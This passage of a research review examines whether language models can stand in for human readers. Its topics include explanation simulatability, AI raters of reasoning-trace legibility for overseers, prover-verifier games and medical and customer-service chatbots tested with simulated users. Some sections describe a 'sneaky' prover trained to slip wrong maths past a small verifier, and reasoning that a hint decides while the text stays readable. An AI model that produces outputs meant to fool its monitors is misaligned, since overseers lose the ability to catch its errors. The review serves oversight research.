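This is probably because the reader and the classifier make mistakes on the same texts. For example, both may mislabel a surgeon's biography that mostly discusses teeth. The reader labels the text from its own knowledge of the task, which Poché and colleagues call a shortcut, and the explanation changes few of its answers. Its predictions under different prompts, including the barest one, agreed with each other 77% to 90% of the time.

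### Did the readers use the explanations?

Uninformative explanations could account for some of the small gains, but the results for IMDB film reviews suggest that they aren't the only cause. Every reader gave the true label for more than 90% of the reviews in the condition with the least information, and also when shown only the concepts for each category. Across all conditions, readers agreed with the classifier on only 45% to 53% of the reviews. They were predicting whether the review was positive, and neither the explanations nor the examples of the classifier's decisions got them to predict what the classifier would decide.

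Two concept methods both scored 71.2% on the dentist, physician and surgeon biographies, a result that is also hard to attribute to poor explanations alone. One method, a sparse autoencoder, gave "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth, board-certified" as its main concept for "dentist". The other, SVD, gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty" as a concept that counts against "dentist" and in favour of "physician", and displayed nothing for "surgeon".

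The standard prompt asked the reader to classify texts and did not mention imitating another system, so the researchers also tried a version that told the reader to reproduce the classifier's output even when it disagreed. Scores generally fell. The instruction alone was not enough to make these models simulate a classifier, although larger models, or models that reason before answering, might respond differently.

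Explanations helped most on sets of emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger, annoyance and neutral, where readers could rely less on their own labels. Poché and colleagues do not claim that the readers never use explanations, and these results support that caution.

Nobody knows whether people would take the same shortcut, because neither ConSim nor the replication had human readers. People also know what a dentist is, so they might mistakenly label the biography instead of predicting the classifier's answer. The replication compares the models' behaviour to goal neglect, in which people understand an instruction but fail to act on it.

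### Hiding the category names

ConSim replaced the category names with labels such as "Class_0" and "Class_1", so that a reader who recognises a surgeon still has to work out which label the classifier uses for surgeons. With these labels, explanations clearly raised scores in the original experiments, which seemed to show that the reader was now using them.

The replication tested this remedy with a deliberately empty explanation, in which the only concept for each category was the category's name. For "Class_0", the concept might be "surgeon". The reader learns what the hidden label means, but nothing about how the classifier makes decisions.

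When the names were hidden, the empty explanation's average score was 13.8 points above no explanation and 2.2 points above the sparse autoencoder, the best real method. When the names were visible, it differed from no explanation by only 0.2 points.

By subtraction, the sparse autoencoder gained 11.6 points over no explanation when the category names were hidden, and at most a few points when they were visible. Much of that larger gain could come from decoding the labels, since "dentistry" and "teeth" identify a category almost as well as its name does. Removing the names from the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because synonyms would still reveal them.

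This fault is in the test and could affect human readers too, since a person can also guess what "Class_0" means from a list of dental terms. Poché and colleagues recommend that any test with hidden names include an empty explanation like theirs as a baseline for real methods to beat. They also recommend using more examples that the classifier gets wrong, because a reader who simply gives the true label will fail to predict the classifier's answer on those.

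### People and models predicting the same model

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) tested self-explanations, a language model's explanations of its own answers, with both human and model readers. The human readers were 28 student volunteers, most of them frequent users of language models. They saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a related question, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the second one. They then did the same task with GPT-4's explanation of its first answer also shown.

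One question was whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 said no, and its explanation emphasized that Oscars and pins have different shapes, weights and purposes. The follow-up question was whether the Oscars could replace the pins if someone modified them to the same size, shape and weight. The explanation doesn't settle how GPT-4 would answer that.

People's accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them. With 100 questions for each of seven kinds of follow-up, a two-point change could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. People always saw the explanations second, so practice may also account for some of either increase.

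The model readers appeared to benefit far more, with average gains of about 31 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 15 for the stronger GPT-4.1, across explanations written by three models. But these gains are not on the same scale as the human one, because the models could answer that they were unable to guess, which counted as wrong, while people always had to choose yes or no. An explanation could therefore raise a model's score just by getting it to answer yes or no.

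A large part of the gains comes from declining fewer questions. In one typical condition, GPT-4.1 answered 77% of the questions without GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning and 92% with it. Its overall accuracy rose from 66% to 81%, but its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer rose only from 86% to 88%. If it had flipped a coin whenever it declined, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 78% to 85%, a gain of 7 points instead of 15. On the same kind of follow-up question, people's accuracy rose from 46% to 47%. The average gains are approximate because some rows of the published results can't be right: they report more correct answers than answers.

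People started at 61%, so their small gain could have been larger. Their written comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that also covered the follow-up question. At other times, a plausible detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. One participant read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some others and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

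### Agreement stayed the same

Explanations did not bring human and model predictions closer together. Hong and Roth report agreement of 60.1% without explanations and 59.1% with them. These figures match the results for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The results for GPT-4.1 average about 57% in both conditions.

Agreement of 60% is low for yes-or-no predictions. Over the full set of GPT-4 explanations, when GPT-3.5 Turbo chose to answer, it was right about 84% of the time without an explanation and 86% with one. If it was equally accurate on the questions that people saw, and its mistakes were unrelated to theirs, it would agree with people on about 58% of questions without explanations and 60% with them. The observed agreement rates are close to these, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were little help in identifying which predictions people would get wrong.

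The steady average for GPT-4.1 also hides large changes in opposite directions. Its agreement with people rose from 34% to 60% on questions that altered a condition, like the one about the Oscars, but fell from 66% to 48% on questions with added background facts. Each figure comes from only about 50 questions, but they give no reason to think that a model reader will respond to an explanation as a person does.

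Hong and Roth conclude that self-explanations help both people and models predict behaviour. For people, the evidence shows only that the explanations made them much more confident and perhaps slightly more accurate.

### A ranking made without human readers

The same researchers, Hong and Roth, compared several kinds of explanation in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), using only models as readers. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the first answer. The study used 1,204 pairs of questions.

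As a check, the researchers repeated the test for one of the models, Llama 3 8B, with DeepSeek-R1 as the reader. The table shows the percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions.

| Explanation of Llama's answer | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 17.9 |
| Most influential sentence | 16.9 | 3.9 |
| Sentence plus its key word | 8.9 | 3.9 |
| Justification after the answer | 3.2 | 1.6 |
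| Influential text, reworded by a model | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −0.1 |

The two readers ranked the explanations in nearly the same order, but the gain from the most influential sentence was more than four times as large for GPT-5 mini as for the other reader. Which explanations rank highest may also depend on the task. In the January study, step-by-step reasoning had no clear advantage over a justification written afterwards.

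It is also unclear how much the readers learned about the particular model. When GPT-5 mini received one model's reasoning and had to predict a different model's answers, it still gained 16 to 23 points. Mistral 7B's reasoning was more useful for predicting the other two models than for predicting Mistral itself. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task, and a smaller part from information specific to the model.

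The setup may have encouraged this. The prompts printed in the paper give the reader both questions and the first answer, but not the Wikipedia passage, so an explanation that quotes the passage could help by supplying the missing text. Even a randomly chosen sentence from the passage improved predictions of Llama's answers by about 4.5 points.

The study did not test the explanations on people. As a second check, it trained a small language model to imitate the answers of the models under study, with and without their explanations. Step-by-step reasoning was again the only type of explanation that consistently helped, which strengthens the evidence that it contains something other models can use. Hong and Roth do not establish how closely a model reader's results match what people would gain, and their January study suggests the difference could be large.

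### Using model readers to screen explanations

Even if model readers can't replace people, they could still help decide which explanations deserve a human study. This requires only that the model puts explanations in roughly the right order. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, set out when that should work. If a model's average score for explanation $i$ differs from the human average $\mu_i$ by an error $\epsilon_i$, the order of two explanations is certain to survive when

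$$|\epsilon_i - \epsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|$$

A model's errors can be large without changing the order of the conditions, as long as they are similar in each, as with Judge Y in the leaflet example. In one of the human studies, people learned to predict blood alcohol levels. They scored 59.0% without explanations and 63.6% after reading counterfactual explanations. A model that scored 20 points too high without explanations and 15 points too high with them would get 79.0% and 78.6%, reversing the order.

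Kenny and colleagues tested 14 models on adaptations of five human studies and found a generally positive match with the human rankings. In the study where healthcare professionals used explanations to improve a classifier, 12 of the 14 models leaned towards the human order, but only five did so clearly. That study compared three kinds of explanation, so a model guessing at random would get the order right one time in six. The researchers expect rankings to be fragile when the differences in the human results are small, and they intend the method to complement user testing.

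Differences between methods are often small in this work. In the replication of ConSim, the best concept method led the others by less than two points on average when the category names were visible. If the gaps are as small for people, a model's ranking of the methods would be reliable only if its errors were almost identical across them.

If an explanation doesn't help a model, that is also a weak reason to reject it, because a reader that doesn't need an explanation gains nothing from a good one. The choice of reader looks especially important in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tested explanations with five model readers, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. After the researchers trained models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations helped the weaker readers but misled the stronger ones, often because the explanations were specific, confident and wrong. These explanations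 would fail a test that used only a strong reader and pass one that used only a weak reader.

Screening is therefore easiest to justify when the classifier's behaviour is hard to guess, the real explanations have to outperform an empty one, and several different readers get the same result. Researchers can reasonably postpone human studies of an explanation that fails under those conditions and spend the budget on others. If an explanation passes, how much it helps people is still unknown.

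## Model reasoning rated for how easily a person could follow it

In the tests of simulatability, researchers supplied an explanation and measured whether it improved predictions. Reasoning models produce a text similar to an explanation for every question. Before answering, they write out steps, sometimes hundreds, in which they try an approach, check it and often start again. Researchers call this text a chain of thought or a reasoning trace.

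Overseers want to read models' reasoning traces for signs of trouble. If a model writes that it will trick a user into handing over access to a computer, someone who reads that in time can stop it. This depends on people being able to follow the traces. People can read only a small share of them, so researchers have begun to measure readability with AI judges. The resulting score can mix up whether another model can use the text, whether a person can follow it, and whether it shows what produced the answer.

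### Legibility and coverage

In October 2025, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed scoring model reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility and on coverage. Legibility measures whether the person who set the question could read and follow the reasoning unaided, in the language of the question. Coverage measures whether the text contains every step that person would need to reach the same answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro assigns both scores, using a long prompt with examples.

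In one example, the problem is to find the hypotenuse of a right triangle whose other sides are 3 and 4. A trace that names Pythagoras' theorem and works through to 5 gets full marks for both legibility and coverage. The same reasoning in German gets 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage. A trace that only states that the square root of 25 is 5 gets 4 for legibility but 2 for coverage, because it skips most of the working.

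Neither score penalises wrong turns or length. The researchers use only hard questions that the model answered correctly. On easy questions a model may not need its written steps, and on questions it gets wrong, a muddled trace may just mean that the question was too difficult.

To test the rater, the researchers damaged good traces. They first took one chemistry trace that a human had judged perfect and replaced its explanations with flowery nonsense or removed steps. They revised the rater's prompt until its scores matched what they expected. On a larger set of traces, they encoded the text, rewrote it in an invented language, swapped in random words or deleted paragraphs. Legibility scores fell to between 0% and 50% of the maximum when they scrambled the text. Coverage scores fell when they removed steps, while legibility scores often stayed high.

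Undamaged traces from each of five models averaged at least 97% for legibility and 95% for coverage. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, got 99.2% and 98.1%. When the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the traces instead, the lowest legibility average dropped from 97.3% to 93.6%, and the other models' averages changed less.

The only human reader in the validation was the person who judged the chemistry trace. The validation therefore shows that the rater detects gibberish and missing paragraphs, but not that a person could follow a trace that scores 99%. The scores can serve as the lower bound the researchers intend only if Gemini doesn't overestimate what people can follow.

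Coverage is vulnerable here because a strong rater can fill in a missing step so easily that it doesn't count the step as missing. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge that the rater's abilities determine which steps a trace can leave out. The problem is probably worst on the questions they used, many of which are at graduate level or harder.

The scores are better suited to early warning, the use the researchers recommend. If a new training method cut a model's legibility score from 99% to 60%, developers would have good reason to investigate, even without knowing exactly how well people could follow the earlier traces. It is riskier to use the scores to show that one method's traces are more readable than another's. *CLORE* (2026), a method for making reasoning more efficient, averages three commercial models' estimates of how much of a trace is illegible or irrelevant, to reduce the bias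 of any one judge. Averaging won't remove an error that all three share, such as overestimating what people can follow.

### How people rated DeepSeek-R1's reasoning

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked 100 people directly how easily they could follow reasoning traces. Every participant saw five questions about events that overlapped in time, each with an answer and a trace. A quarter of the participants read DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning. The others read a summary of it, an explanation written afterwards, or a short correct derivation that a program generated from the facts.

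| Text | Could follow each step (out of 5) | Mental demand (lower is easier) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summary of it | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanation written afterwards | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Program-generated derivation | 4.84 | 2.31 |

People found R1's reasoning the hardest to follow by a wide margin, even though the Gemini rater gave the same model's traces near-perfect legibility scores. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the questions were different and the Gemini rubric allows for long, wandering text. But overseers with hundreds of traces to read can't spend that much patience on each one, so in practice they may not follow traces that a more patient reader could.

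Bhambri and colleagues also trained four small models on each kind of text. R1's reasoning produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, while the derivations that people liked best were among the least useful for training. A text's value for training a model can therefore be a poor guide to its value to people. But this result is little evidence of how well a model would do as a stand-in reader, because training on a text is different from reading it.

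These ratings measure how easy the reading felt. They don't measure whether people would have caught a mistake, which matters more for oversight.

### Solutions that a small model can check

An earlier experiment at OpenAI did measure whether people caught mistakes, and it is the main case in which what helped a model reader also helped people. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a large model from the GPT-4 family only to answer grade-school maths problems correctly. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible.

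Separately, they trained the original version of the large model through a game with a much smaller model, which had used about a thousandth of the computing power in its initial training. The large model is the prover and the small one the verifier. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. The prover learns two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier rates highly. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier rates highly.

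In the next round, the verifier also trains on the prover's solutions, including the sneaky ones, so a trick that fooled it once is less likely to work again.

In one problem from the game, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. An early sneaky solution correctly gave Shawna's age as 9 but gave 5 times 9 as 36. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75, but made no arithmetic errors. The later mistake is harder to spot because the reader has to compare the solution with the question.

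In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements about whether a solution was correct. They had 45 seconds for each solution and no calculator or scratch paper. Half of the solutions were correct. The contractors made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness as on solutions from a less heavily trained model.

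Over the rounds of the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and quickly, and by the end they did as well as they had with solutions from the model before any of this training. But the prover's accuracy in maths rose about half as much as with training for correctness alone.

### Why the benefit may have carried over

The researchers were surprised that training against a small verifier model also helped people. One likely reason is that the verifier and the contractors had the same task, deciding whether a solution was right, and the researchers knew the true answer. Unlike the Gemini rater, the verifier didn't have to estimate what a person would understand.

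The verifier's limits may also have resembled those of a person in a hurry. Neither could easily solve the problem from scratch, so both needed a solution that spelled out its steps. The sneaky role probably also removed many of the tricks that would earn high scores from a small model without helping other readers.

The variations that failed fit this explanation. With a verifier ten times smaller still, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover was good at maths but its solutions were hard to read. The researchers hadn't tuned the training for these sizes, so they can't rule out a technical cause. In another version, they rewarded the prover for convincing the verifier, whether or not the answer was right. People's accuracy in judging the solutions didn't improve from one round to the next, which suggests that a small model's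 approval isn't enough on its own.

That last result and the evidence that sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch both come from a weaker pilot study. Its ten participants saw the rounds in order over a month and may have learned or tired along the way. The main finding about helpful solutions comes from the larger study, which randomly assigned solutions to people. But that study used only one set of easy, fairly standardised maths problems, and nobody has shown that the benefit extends to problems the human checker couldn't solve.

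Another obstacle is the loss of accuracy, which researchers call the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) propose to avoid it by leaving one model free to solve the problem and training a second to translate the solution into a form that a weaker system can check. This may be a good way to catch wrong answers, but the overseer then reads the translation instead of the reasoning that produced the answer. That is a disadvantage if the overseer wants to find out what the first model was doing.

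### Reasoning that weaker models can continue

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, studied how well weaker models can use a stronger model's reasoning. They collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They gave two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, longer and longer openings of a trace and let them continue from each one to an answer. A trace's "transfer utility" is the small models' accuracy averaged over all the cut-off points.

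GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most accurate of the 12 models at solving the problems but ranked near the bottom for transfer utility. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the highest-performing models produce some of the least useful traces. Their ranking is more mixed, because Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for the third-highest accuracy, ranked first and third for transfer utility.

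The Gemini rater gave GPT-OSS-120B nearly 97% for coverage, so it seems a strong model can fill in gaps that stop a small one. People would presumably fall somewhere between the two, depending on how much they know about the subject.

Longer traces also tended to be more useful to the small models, which may help explain why DeepSeek-R1 did well here and badly with Bhambri and colleagues' participants. Repetition gives a small model more chances to pick up the argument but makes a trace more work for a person to read. The ranking stayed broadly similar after the researchers adjusted for length, so length isn't the only factor.

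They also tested whether transfer utility predicts how well a weak model can spot wrong answers. It did in maths, where the traces that Phi-3-Mini marked as wrong were more often actually wrong if they came from models with high transfer utility (a rank correlation of about 0.9). The relationship was less consistent for logic puzzles. For science questions, it disappeared after they adjusted for length, probably because a small model lacks the facts needed to check the answers.

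These results are directly relevant to a company that plans to use a small model as its monitor, at least for maths. They don't measure how easily people can follow the reasoning, because the study had no human readers. Roytburg and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they say that legibility for people could differ.

### Which steps changed the answer?

Even a trace that everyone can follow may not show why the model gave its answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), Du, Hoyle and colleagues measured the effect of individual steps by restarting a model from different points in its own reasoning. They stopped it just before a step, let it finish 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. Then they did the same from just after the step. The importance of the step is the difference:

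$$\text{importance} = P(\text{same answer after the step}) - P(\text{same answer before it})$$

In one geometry problem, the model wrote two sentences that both look like routine self-checking. In the first, it wrote that it might have made an error in setting up the problem and would check again, which made no difference to its chance of reaching the final answer. Later, it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of one point, which raised the chance from about 52% to 94%, an importance of 0.42.

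The researchers counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it had changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points. In the main experiment, only about 2% of steps qualified. They also asked language models to identify the consequential steps from the text. The best model, Qwen3.6-27B, did better than chance, but it scored only one-ninth to one-sixth of the maximum that the noisy measurements allowed.

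Training improved the judges' results, mostly on traces that ended in a wrong answer. When the trained judges listed the 0.5% of steps they considered most important, 55% to 60% of those steps were consequential in traces that ended in a wrong answer, compared with 8% to 16% in traces that ended in a correct one. Part of the gap may arise because models often reached a wrong answer abruptly in the last step, so a judge could do well just by choosing that step.

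A reasonable objection to this definition of importance is that a step can score zero even though the answer depends on it. If a model adding up a restaurant bill would get the subtotal right every time, for example, the step that works out the subtotal has an importance of zero. A judge that marks this step as important has misjudged its effect on the model but understood the arithmetic. Du and colleagues accept that a step's effect on the model can differ from its role in the calculation. Their measure identifies what changed the model's course, which an overseer looking for the cause of a bad decision would also want to know.

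People seem to find a related task hard too. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, removed single sentences from the reasoning of two models and recorded whether a later sentence changed. They then showed 80 people with university degrees the original text and asked which of four earlier sentences had changed the later one when removed. The participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

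One of the problems was about a man who runs 60-metre sprints, and the model wrote that each sprint is 60 metres. Removing a remark about breaking the problem down step by step changed what the model wrote there. Removing an earlier sentence that gave the distance had no effect, although a reader would naturally guess that the model's statement depended on it.

The test is harsh because it counts changes to a later sentence even if the final answer would have stayed the same. The maths problems were also easy enough that the models may hardly have needed their reasoning. Still, being able to follow the arithmetic barely helped participants identify what the model had relied on. Du and colleagues tested no people and Levy and colleagues tested no AI judges on this task, so it's unknown whether people and AI judges would choose the same wrong sentences.

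Du and colleagues also found that reasoning can have almost no effect on the answer. They gave a small reasoning model 100 stories about personal conflicts and asked whether the author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its traces contained at least one consequential step. With a hint that the author was not in the wrong, only 15% did, and the model's answer matched the hint 95% of the time. A legibility rater could correctly give such a trace full marks because a person could follow every sentence, even though the hint had usually determined the answer before the reasoning began.

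Emmons and colleagues reduce this risk by scoring only hard problems. In Du and colleagues' experiments, traces for the hardest maths competitions almost always contained at least one consequential step, while traces for easier problems often had none. An overseer who reads a trace for a hard problem can therefore be fairly confident that some of the reasoning mattered, but will have trouble telling which part.

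## Simulated users and real users of medical chatbots

Unlike an overseer reading a finished reasoning trace, someone who asks a chatbot about a headache helps produce the text by choosing which symptoms to mention and which questions to ask. They then have to decide what to do. A simulated user, a language model that takes this person's place, therefore has to leave out and misunderstand the same things a real user would.

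Developers already test medical chatbots with simulated users. In *SIM-UT* (2026), simulated users exchange WhatsApp messages with triage chatbots, which advise people how urgently they need care. The most direct check on this practice is a trial that gave people and simulated patients the same task.

### The trial

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Each acted out one or two of ten medical scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema with friends. The scenarios also included irrelevant details, such as the patient's degree subject, so participants had to work out which details mattered.

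Participants chose the service they needed from five options, ranging from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right service for each. Four other doctors then listed the conditions they would consider, and the conditions a participant named counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' combined list.

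The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

When given the full scenarios directly, the three models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right service 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right service in fewer than 44.2%.

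The control group did better than the chatbot users at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of success. If a third of the chatbot users' answers were right, about 47% of the control group's were. The groups didn't differ significantly in choosing a service, and all tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

### Where the information was lost

The researchers also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which shows how much was lost before and after the chatbot replied. The table shows the percentage of cases with at least one relevant condition.

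| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone, given the full scenario | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Conversation with a person | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |
| Person's final answer | under 34.5 | under 34.5 | under 34.5 |

On average, results fell by about 26 points from the first row to the second, and by at least 34 more from the second to the third. Command R+ did worst when tested alone but mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, though the differences between chatbots in the second row are within the margin of error.

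Part of the first loss happened because users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of chatbot and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only some of the information needed. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked.

The chatbots also mishandled what people told them. Two focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". Another recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line. In two conversations, the chatbot began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones as the user gave more details.

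Small differences in wording could greatly change a chatbot's advice. The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes two users who sent very similar messages about the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room. The other wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and GPT-4o told the user to go to the emergency room.

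The second loss happened when people chose among the suggestions. On average, a chatbot mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and people named 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have given about 34%, so people were only slightly better than chance at recognising the correct ones.

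People also conversed with the chatbot in different ways. Several mostly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot could reply. One user seems to have withheld information on purpose to test the chatbot's suggestions against it later. Others steered the chatbot away from its mistakes. Simulated patients would need to reproduce this mix of habits to predict how a group of real patients would do.

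### Patients played by GPT-4o

For the simulated version of the trial, Bean and colleagues adapted a prompt from earlier work on simulated medical interviews, which they describe as the state of the art. GPT-4o played every patient. They told it in the prompt that it had no medical knowledge and had to assess its own symptoms using the written scenario and help from an AI model. They also told it to use everyday language, keep its messages fairly short, invent no symptoms and never reveal that it was working from a scenario. GPT-4o then talked to one of the three chatbots until it had answered both questions. They ran each combination of chatbot and scenario ten times, for 300 conversations in total.

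| Percentage correct | Relevant condition | Right service |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | 94.9 | 56.3 |
| Simulated patient with a chatbot | 60.7 | 57.3 |
| Person with a chatbot | under 34.5 | under 44.2 |

Simulated patients were 34 points worse than the chatbots alone at naming a condition, a little over half the drop that occurred with real people. But they chose the right service as often as the chatbots did alone, so a developer who relied on them would have concluded that conversation did not harm the decision about where to seek care. Real people were at least 12 points worse than the chatbots at that decision.

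The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. The same model played the patient ten times, with the same instructions, for each of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario. In 26 combinations, it chose the right service either all ten times or never. This is a serious weakness in safety testing, where it may matter most whether one person in twenty will stay at home with a bleed around the brain.

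*The Average Patient* (2026) found a similar lack of variety when models filled in psychiatric questionnaires as patients. Across 17 models, simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real people with the same total score. On most questionnaires, the simulated patients reported nearly every symptom at a middling level, whereas two real patients with the same total can have quite different symptoms. Language models have the same tendency when answering opinion surveys.

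### Did simulated patients struggle with the same scenarios?

A simulation with inflated scores could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people find difficult. To test this, Bean and colleagues fitted a line for each chatbot, predicting people's accuracy on a scenario from the simulated patients' accuracy. A slope of 0 would mean that the simulation gave no information about people's accuracy. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients' accuracy differed by ten points between two scenarios, people's accuracy tended to differ by ten points too.

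For choosing a service, the slopes were 0.33 with GPT-4o, 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 with Command R+. The researchers call this weakly predictive. The relationship may be slightly more useful than that suggests, because almost all the simulated scores were 0% or 100%. A slope of 0.33 means that people did about 33 percentage points better on the scenarios that simulated patients always got right than on those they always got wrong, which would be a useful hint. But each slope is based on only ten scenarios, and the margins of error run from 0.25 to 0.38, so only the GPT-4o slope is clearly above zero.

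The slopes for naming a relevant condition were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01. The margins are again wide, up to 0.51, but there is no sign that the simulated patients had trouble with the same scenarios as people.

### Exam scores are a separate matter

Bean and colleagues also compared people's results with the models' scores on MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. They selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually scored above the human pass mark of about 60%, and they outscored the people using them in 56 of 60 comparisons. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with people's results.

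This finding is about the conversation that exam questions leave out, and it would hold even if simulated patients behaved exactly like real ones. An exam question already contains the relevant symptoms, so nobody can forget to mention them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the missing stage the preformulation gap, the work of turning what a patient experiences into a case that someone can diagnose. Doctors do this by taking a history. The paper cites a study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis made after the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Simulated patients are meant to restore this stage to the test. In the Oxford trial they did so only in part, probably because GPT-4o has the medical knowledge to pick out the symptoms a doctor would want to hear about, even when instructed to act as if it had none.

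### How far the trial's results extend

The participants weren't ill and received £2.25 each for acting out scenarios. A worried patient might write more carefully and read the replies more closely. On the other hand, the scenarios gave participants a written description of their symptoms, which a real patient has to notice and put into words. Low effort can't easily explain why the control group did better, since it had the same scenarios and the same pay. But because boredom doesn't affect GPT-4o, low effort could explain some of the difference between the results of people and simulated patients.

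The simulated arm was also added to the preregistered plan later, and it used one model with one prompt. Its results are strong evidence against that simulation, which was a standard one, but weaker evidence against simulated patients in general.

The chatbots are also old, since Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. They say it's unclear whether better models will do better with real users. Even when tested without users, newer models don't necessarily give better advice. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases. The best model reached 74% accuracy, and newer models showed no overall improvement.

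A chatbot that asks better questions might still reduce the first loss. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) built one that asks for missing details before it answers. In a randomised, blinded study, people with their own health questions rated it more helpful and relevant than an ordinary chatbot, though the ratings don't measure whether they reached better conclusions.

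Google has since tried its medical system AMIE on patients with real complaints. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), AMIE interviewed patients of a primary care clinic, and its lists of possible diagnoses were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's doctors. The study had 98 patients and no comparison group (Live Well News, *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients*, 2026). It suggests that a chatbot designed to take a medical history can get the necessary information from people. It provides less evidence about the second loss, because it evaluated AMIE's diagnoses rather than the patients' own. A closer repeat of the Oxford trial, registered in November 2025 and listed by Syfrah (2025), compares people using a language model with people using a search engine on 48 written cases.

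### Simulated customers are too easy to serve

Larger comparisons of simulated and real users come from customer service. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, an AI agent handles requests to an airline or an online shop, and a language model normally plays the customer. A program then checks whether the final bookings or orders in the database are correct.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced simulated customers with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that played the customer, and the highest was 77.8%.

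The conversations suggest why. As in the medical trial, the simulated users supplied information that real users left the agent to ask for. A simulated customer would often give a name, an email address, an order number and a date in one message, while a person might only mention a return under the name Sarah. About 29% of people's messages were very short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% of people's messages were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's.

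Some of the 14-point difference may come from the scoring. People rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed the automatic check as successful. A conversation can fail when the check expects one exact outcome and the customer settles for a reasonable alternative. This probably happens less often with simulated customers, which stick closely to their instructions.

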